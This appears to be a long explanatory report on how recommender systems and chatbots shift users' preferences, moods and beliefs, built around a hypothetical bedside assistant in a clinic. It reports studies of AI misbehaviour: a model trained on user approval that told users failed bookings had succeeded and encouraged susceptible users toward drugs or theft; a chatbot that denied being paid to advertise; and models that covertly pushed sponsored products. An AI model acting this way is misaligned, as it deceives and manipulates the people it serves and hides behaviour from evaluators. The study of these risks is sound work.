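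*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a later theoretical paper, gives the user a more active part. In its model, the platform earns a reward for every click, and a user whose opinion has drifted too far from where it began becomes less likely to click. Under the paper's assumptions, this protects the user's opinion better than clicking at a constant rate, but the user must notice the drift and be free to ignore what the platform offers. Friends who still follow the recommendations can also pass some of the recommendations' influence on to the user.

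### Which version of the person should count

Suppose that before her operation, a patient tells the system to keep pushing her to exercise, even if she later objects. Three weeks later, she tells it to stop. She may have learned something about her own limits, or the system may have made staying in bed so pleasant that she has lost interest in walking. If the system is supposed to satisfy her preferences, somebody has to decide whether it should follow the earlier one or the later one.

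*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this problem in the notation by adding a symbol, θ, for the person's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges what happens. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the next state, so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person at different times. An action can change θ as well as s.

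In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. The total is zero over two steps and +100 over three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, will therefore convert him if its horizon is three steps or longer, even though the original Bob would be appalled by the change.

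Using only Bob's original judgement seems to solve this but creates other problems. If Bob had been a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he became.

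Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to turn her into someone who is easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing if she ends up content |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
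| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system gets no credit for helping her to develop further |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on how it develops | The system may be able to do very little |
| The person's at the next step only | The system may use clickbait and is less capable |
| One version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it may still change her |
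| Every version's, with none worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

They found that each answer either allowed influence that people would object to or was too cautious to be much use. Adjusting the horizon doesn't solve the problem. A short horizon discourages influence that takes many steps to be rewarded, but it encourages clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and erodes users' trust in the platform only later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

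Many of the bedside system's actions raise no conflict. The patient would probably want her daughter's message delivered on time whether she was asked before surgery, now, or at home next month. The last row of the table is a reasonable default for actions the system initiates, because it lets the system act where her preferences at those times agree. Where they disagree, the clinic should ask her, and should be more suspicious of a new preference if the system both helped create it and benefits from it.

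### Training on users' approval

Training a language model on users' ratings can create the same incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. They had it talk with users simulated by other language models, which gave it the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

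Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Simulated users disliked hearing that a booking tool had failed and could not see the tool themselves, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

Most real users would probably not reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged harmful behaviour only with them and gave everyone else suitable advice. The model could also use other differences between the two groups to tell them apart when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

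When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy than it had before training, so average scores did not reveal the problem. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in the booking task. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

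When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice, but a bedside system asked why it said something might justify harmful advice in the same way.

The susceptible users were simulated, and the researchers decided which responses those users would reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real people would give such ratings or whether a commercial developer's safeguards would catch the resulting behavior. Its most useful finding for a clinic is that a system can behave well with 98% of patients because it learned during training to tell them apart from the other 2%.

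### Advertising inside a reply

An operator can also instruct a model to steer people. Researchers have tested this on real participants, mostly with advertising. Their results show how well steering works once a system does it, but not how often training would produce steering unprompted.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages and worked suitable products into its answers. They asked 179 people to do everyday tasks with it, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, 61 saw unlabelled ads, and about as many saw the same kind of ads with a "Sponsored" link below the reply.

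Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One said the chatbot must have mentioned two course providers because they were popular and trustworthy. With the stronger of the two models, people rated replies with hidden advertising as more credible and helpful than replies without it. About half of the people shown the label did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. Far more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. When one person asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no.

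The groups were small, and Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot and its products but not purchases. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger test with a real choice. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick an e-book to receive, using either a search page or one of five leading models. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

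| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

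The last column gives the share of the books people named as promoted that had actually been promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Changing the order of the books had little effect, and most of the influence came from what the chatbot said about them. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Telling the model to hide its purpose made it less persuasive, but it still influenced far more people than placement did, and hardly any of them could tell which books it had favoured.

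Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group. People the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. The experiment therefore showed little sign of outcome harm. The hidden steering was still a process harm, and results for a cheap e-book are weak evidence of what would happen with a stairlift or an extra week in a clinic.

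Companies that put advertising in assistants have so far been more cautious than these experiments. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed the companies' official documents and found that advertisements were commonly labelled clearly and kept visually separate from the reply. It found no public documentation of an open auction for placing sponsored content inside the generated text. Two of the researchers behind the 179-person trial noted in Inside Retail in April 2026 that OpenAI had promised advertisements would not alter ChatGPT's answers.

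The models themselves would do little to stop a company that changed its mind. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator's instructions gently favoured it. In the paper's own experiments, a short request for a table comparing the options, which any user can make, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. A patient who can only listen could ask the system to read out every option with its price.

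An auditor also has to ask the same question many times. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. Neither a stated preference nor a single suspicious answer shows that anyone paid for a recommendation.

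### Whether selection changes mood

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) is the best-known test of whether selected content can change mood. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. It left out some friends' posts containing positive words for one group and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar number of posts at random.

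The researchers then counted emotional words in people's own posts. In the group that saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. In the group that saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06.

These effects are tiny. The largest had a Cohen's d of 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. The study had so many participants that even effects this small were unlikely to be due to chance. It measured the words people posted, which may differ from how they felt. For example, someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

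People who saw fewer emotional posts also wrote less. Those shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group. A company that wants people to post therefore has a reason to show them emotional content, regardless of how it affects their mood.

Nobody had asked the participants whether they wanted to take part. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its ethics rules for human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but he was concerned that its practices might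 not have fully met the principles of informed consent and a chance to opt out.

The dispute exposed a gap that still matters to a clinic. In *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, Fiske, who had edited the Facebook paper for the journal, and Hauser pointed out that companies constantly experiment on their users, whose only protection is agreements that few people read. According to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019), the backlash surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook. A vendor that tests playlists on patients may likewise see this as routine product improvement, while the patients would call it an experiment on their mood.

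Researchers can study emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed by only observing. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) did this with a random sample of Twitter users. They compared the emotions in users' posts with those in the posts the users had just seen, and used a statistical baseline to allow for some other explanations. But friends may be gloomy at the same time because their team lost, and observation alone can't fully separate a shared cause like this from contagion.

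### Experiments that rearrange the feed

More recent experiments have obtained consent and used a browser extension to reorder the feed without the platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this for 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One group kept the platforms' own ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, such as rankings that moved up posts showing curiosity or compassion, or that added news from reliable sources.

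Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two main American parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other, each rated from 0 to 100, shrank by about 1.5 points. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and others moved polarising posts down people's feeds, which narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, and their participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

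The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feed there. Changing the feed on every device might have a larger effect. Still, these results give little support to the idea that rearranging a feed greatly changes the average person's general well-being. Rearranging it may affect momentary feelings more. Stray and colleagues cite work by Milli and others in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed political tweets the platform had recommended.

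The new rankings also increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day, but reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. A kinder feed therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform, but a company that rewards its ranking system only for time might adopt the change on X and reject it on Facebook.

*Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) tested more directly the link between people's mood and how long they stay on a feed. The researchers altered the emotional character of the pictures in a feed made from real social media posts. Participants browsed for five minutes and could move to a second feed after 30 seconds. The edits changed both what people felt and when they moved on. This is the same sequence as in the invented example, from content to mood to use, though only over a few minutes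 in a laboratory task.

### Recommenders that estimate mood

In the example with policies A and B, the system changes the patient's mood without measuring it, but some recommenders do estimate their users' moods. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on recommenders that use people's feelings. It distinguishes emotions, which are brief reactions to something in particular, such as fear when a walking frame slips; moods, which last longer and need no particular cause, such as a week of gloom; and attitudes, which are stable likes and dislikes. Mood-aware systems infer the user's mood from behaviour, circumstances and past choices, and might offer relaxing music after a stressful day.

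The bedside system could use an estimate of a patient's mood to detect that sad songs are making her evenings worse and play something else, or to find the evenings when she is most likely to keep talking. The clinic needs such an estimate to penalise the system for low days, so banning it would also remove a safeguard. It makes more sense to restrict what the estimate is for and to keep it out of any calculation that rewards the system for being used.

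A recommender can also match a patient's mood without improving it. A patient who feels low may choose sad songs and rate them highly, and a recommender that learns from her ratings will supply more. The songs may comfort her or keep her low. Her ratings don't show which, so somebody has to ask her how she feels an hour later.

### How a small average can hide a large effect

Suppose a clinic tests a new playlist on 1,000 patients and measures mood on a scale of 0 to 100. The playlist lowers the mood of 20 patients by 10 points each and does nothing to the other 980, so the average falls by 0.2 points. If patients' scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, Cohen's d is 0.01, half the size of the largest effects in the Facebook experiment. The average would fall by the same amount if all 1,000 patients had lost 0.2 points, which nobody would notice. The average change could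 also be zero if the playlist cheered up as many people as it saddened.

The Facebook result fits any of these patterns, so a clinic cannot conclude from it that selection is harmless for everyone, or that some people suffered badly. Facebook also removed posts without regard to how each person reacted. A system that learns from individual responses could focus on the people who react most, as the language model trained by Williams and colleagues did with the susceptible 2% of its users. The average effect in the Facebook experiment may therefore understate what such a system could do.

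Comparing the spread of scores would not help much, because in the example the typical difference from the average would grow only from 20 points to about 20.05. The clinic could instead decide in advance which patients are likely to be sensitive and analyze their scores separately. If all 20 sensitive patients were among 100 recently bereaved patients, the average drop in that group would be 2 points, ten times the overall figure. But with only 100 people, ordinary differences between patients could easily hide a drop of 2 points.

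Measuring the same person repeatedly reveals more. If a patient agrees and is free to stop at any time, the clinic could choose at random before each of 60 listening sessions whether she hears her own selection or the system's. She would rate her mood an hour after each session. If her ratings usually vary by about 10 points, 30 sessions of each kind would give a margin of error of roughly 5 points, small enough to detect a drop of 10. The sessions would need to be far enough apart for the effect of one to fade before the next.

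If the clinic tested all 1,000 patients this way at the usual 5% threshold, about 25 of the unaffected ones would still seem to get worse by chance, more than the 20 whom the playlist really harms. The clinic would have to repeat the test with everyone who showed a drop. Nearly all of the 20 would show it again, but probably no more than one of the 25 would.

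## Measuring how persuasive the system is

Researchers who study persuasion mostly compare groups of people instead of trying different arguments on one person, who would still remember what the system told her earlier. They have now made these comparisons with tens of thousands of volunteers, usually on political questions.

### The steps of a trial

Suppose several clinics want to know how much their bedside system can change patients' minds. They choose a question where either answer is harmless, such as whether patients would rather exercise in a group or alone. The trial has seven steps.

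1. Choose the issue and the side that the system will argue. Several issues are better than one, and the system should argue each side with some of the patients, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually easy case.
2. Record the starting belief. Each patient rates a statement such as "I would rather exercise in a group" from 0 to 100. Averaging the answers to two or three similar statements gives a steadier figure.
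3. Assign patients to the persuasion group or the control group by chance.
4. Hold the conversation. Patients in the control group talk to the system for about as long on an unrelated subject, such as travel.
5. Ask the same questions again straight afterwards.
6. Subtract the control group's average final rating from the persuasion group's.
7. Ask once more some weeks later, to find out how much of the effect is left.

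Dropouts can bias the comparison. If the system annoys some patients so much that they quit before the second rating, the ones who stay will make it look more persuasive than it is. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, lost between 2% and 4% of their participants to dropout. When they repeated the analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds, the main results held.

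### What an effect of 8 points means

If the persuasion group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. Every patient may have moved by 8 points, or a fifth of them by 40 while the rest did not move, so the result does not mean that 8% of patients changed their minds. Patients who started at 20 could all move by 8 points and still disagree with the statement.

The number of people a trial needs depends on how small an effect it has to detect and how widely people's ratings vary:

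People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The number of people a trial needs in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect size)². The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an effect of 2 points takes 2,450 people in each group, while detecting an effect of 8 points takes 153.

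Measuring people's starting beliefs reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in final ratings existed before the conversation. If starting and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the starting rating cuts the required number to 36%, or about 880 people per group for the 2-point effect. Even so, a clinic with 300 patients a year would miss most small effects. To detect them, it would have to join with other clinics or ask the developer for a trial.

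Some studies report average absolute change, which counts movement in either direction and is easy to mistake for an effect. If one person moves up by 10 points and another down by 10, the average absolute change is 10 and the average effect is zero. When Shen and colleagues had people seek everyday advice from a chatbot, the average absolute change in belief was 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 15.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

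Ratings taken only before and after a conversation also miss how beliefs change during it. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their beliefs repeatedly during the conversation and found two distinct patterns of change. Models were persuasive in speech as well as in text, which matters for a patient who mostly listens. Moore also tested a cheaper method, in which language models play the people. Ordinary simulated people did not change their beliefs the way real people did, scoring 64 for human-likeness against 80 for a human reference, but a purpose-built simulator scored 81. A vendor that has tested its system only on simulated patients has therefore shown little about how it affects real ones.

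### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these trials between December 2024 and May 2025 and published it in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. To estimate how much each factor added to persuasiveness, the researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person.

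| What the researchers changed | Points added | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in place of a 200-word message | 2.9 and 3.6 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 | 17 models together |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best | 2.3 | Two open Llama 3.1 models |
| The same, on models that companies had already post-trained | 0.6 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 |
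| Training on past persuasive conversations | 0.3, which could be chance | Two open Llama 3.1 models |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | All three experiments |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | All three experiments |

The second model in the third row learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tended to shift beliefs. At every turn the system drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of the smaller Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator without a leading laboratory's budget can therefore build a persuasive system, but it needs records of what changed people's minds.

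Ordinary updates can change how persuasive a model is as much as deliberate training for persuasion can. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two differed only in their post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. A clinic that tests its system can't assume the result still holds after the developer updates the model.

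Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories, appeal to the person's moral values or draw out their views first. The effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

But more claims also meant more false ones. An automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Those conversations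 contained about 22 checkable claims each, 30% of which were inaccurate.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model pushed to give more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

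Hardly anyone can examine 22 claims in nine minutes, and a patient who hears them spoken can't look back at an earlier one, so supplying facts this way may not be rational persuasion, even if it seems to be. David Rand, a senior author of the trial, says in Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by what they leave out.

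### Voters in three countries

On the same day as the *Science* paper, *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin, Rand and others on voters before real elections. People exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one candidate and adapted its case to their stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

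In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Rand told Waldron this was a "shockingly large effect".

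People may be easier to persuade when their opinions are less settled, and by late 2024 most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump. The researchers' experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation, since effects there also reached double digits. A patient's view of a stairlift she first heard of yesterday is probably unsettled too, like a voter's view of a ballot measure.

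Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to stay factual.

### Trials of newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested later models on 19,145 people in two experiments about the American minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their main outcome was whether or not a person supported the policy, so an effect of 20 points means that the share of people supporting it changed by 20 percentage points. This cannot be compared directly with an effect of 10 points on a 100-point scale.

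In August 2025, four chatbots (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) increased support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points compared with a control group. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5 points. The comparison can help campaigns decide how to spend their budgets, but the chatbot conversations took much longer than the video, with a median of 614 words over seven turns.

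In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models and had each one argue against the person's existing view.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The figures are in percentage points. Effects varied so much between issues and sides that the overall figure for Claude has a margin of error of about 10 points. On the minimum wage alone, where the margins of error were about 3 points, Claude still had a larger effect than Grok (16.7 points versus 10.7). The models almost never objected to the task, though in the second experiment Claude once declined to argue for one side and discussed both instead.

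Chen and colleagues used the same instruction about facts as Hackenburg and colleagues, but across all models it gave no advantage, and with GPT-5 it nearly halved the persuasive effect. When another model rated the conversations, the use of sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion. Suggestions to act, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link. Persuasion may have led to those suggestions, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already changing their mind.

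The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues found that persuasion fell when they removed facts, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for more facts than the model would otherwise have used. A persuasive case may need some evidence but gain little from twice as much. Nobody can predict how persuasive a new model will be from an instruction that worked on an old one. The models in this table date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

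### Against people with money at stake

A chatbot may beat a human persuader only because the human isn't trying. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid the human persuaders for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of the paid persuaders. These partners argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

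When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for paid human persuaders. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. The human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that whether AI or people persuade better depends largely on the context.

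Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each question, mostly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed highly confident of a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%), apparently because they had learned that it was unreliable. A patient can learn this too, but only from claims she can check, and she can't check most of what a system tells her about her hip.

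### Changing beliefs that people already hold firmly

In one of the most encouraging results, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, ranging from faked moon landings to vaccine plots. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The model summarized the theory in a sentence, the participant rated their belief in it, and the conversation could then address that participant's own evidence.

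The effect does not seem to depend on people giving special weight to what a machine says. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief also fell when people thought the AI was a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a 2026 trial, used the same design with Claude Sonnet 4 and concluded that the chatbot worked even though people knew it was an AI.

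In another 2026 trial, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. People can therefore discount a source they distrust. But the sponsorship labels in the e-book experiment made no clear difference to what people chose, so a label alone may not be enough to make people discount a source.

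### Why the results on personalisation conflict

Many people expect an AI system to be more persuasive the more it knows about its listener. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) supported this in an early test. GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for people with different personalities, and 120 participants said which of two they found more effective. Extraverts tended to favour the one written for extraverts. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. The pattern appeared again, more weakly, among 471 people, and telling them that an AI had tailored the advertisements made no clear difference. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found similar matching effects for real political advertisements from Facebook, in samples of 440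 and 804 people.

These participants were all judging messages, which doesn't show whether the messages changed their minds. In studies of charity appeals reviewed in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Hackenburg and Margetts measured attitudes before and after political messages and found that having GPT-4 tailor the messages to ten demographic facts made no difference. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) answers the objection that they should have used personality instead. They point out that campaigns can actually obtain facts such as age and party, and that these facts strongly shape political views. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear gain from tailoring.

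*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), the best-known result on the other side, measured changes of opinion. In the study, 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, arguing for an assigned position. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties.

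When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of ending up in closer agreement with it were 1.81 times as high as in debates between humans. The 64.4% figure in news of this result comes from those odds (1.81 ÷ 2.81) and is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded, though the news can give that impression. GPT-4's average advantage was 0.36 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 9 points out of 100, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 15. Without the personal information, GPT-4 was not clearly better than a human. On the topics where people held the strongest views, it was not clearly better even with that information.

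Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average gain of 0.43 points from personalisation. By the formula above, a trial would need about 53,000 people per group to detect a gain that small reliably, or 19,000 after adjusting for starting beliefs. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates of each kind. A trial of that size can detect only large effects, so when it finds one, chance has often exaggerated it.

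The trials also added personal information to different baselines. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even a model with no such information could respond to whatever the person typed, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of knowing more in advance. In the conspiracy trials, the most useful personal information was the person's own argument, which a demographic profile would not contain.

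In two studies of charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of recipient did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the studies.

A short profile adds little when strangers discuss politics. This is weak evidence about the bedside system, because the models in these trials had only a few questionnaire answers, while the bedside system has three weeks of information about one woman, including her fear of falling.

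### How much carries over to daily life

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that a 10-point effect in a trial would be as large in the world. One is that most of the effect fades. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and about a third of the effect remained in those by Lin and colleagues. An 8-point effect would therefore shrink to about 3 points. But even that would be a lasting effect from a nine-minute conversation, and nobody in these trials heard the argument a second time.

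Participants were also paid to take part. Outside a trial, a chatbot competes with television, friends and other chatbots for people's attention, and people can close the window. If only one voter in twenty would talk to a campaign's chatbot, an 8-point effect on those who do averages out to 0.4 points across the electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. Their participants could have stopped after two turns without losing any pay and went on for seven, but they had already chosen to spend their time on surveys.

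Rating a policy at 60 instead of 50 also had no consequences for participants, and people might think harder about a decision that affects them. The quiz is some evidence against this, since many participants believed false arguments even though they lost money by doing so. But the sums were small, and a patient deciding whether to go home might be more careful, or more anxious for someone to tell her what to do.

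Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made them wary, but it could also have led some to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which would inflate the measured effect without any change in belief.

Finally, the people in these trials were mostly healthy enough to sit at a computer and type. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a short writing test. We can't infer from such a sample how a 74-year-old on strong painkillers would respond at 3 a.m. The sceptics' argument about exposure is also much weaker for her, since she hears the system every day and can't leave the conversation.

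### Comparing the change with careful deliberation

To judge whether people changed their views for good reasons, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then ask for their views again. People who disagree about tax policy might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

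Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1) about either some of these proposals or travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after the chats with the average change in the original poll.

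Support for a proposal tended to shift in the same direction after the chats as it had in the polls. This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel. All six models had similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. How much people like a conversation is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences them.

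The one difference was that deliberation in the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chats did not. Hewitt and colleagues suspect the reason is the AI's sycophancy, which a neighbour with opposing views is less likely to show, but they did not test this.

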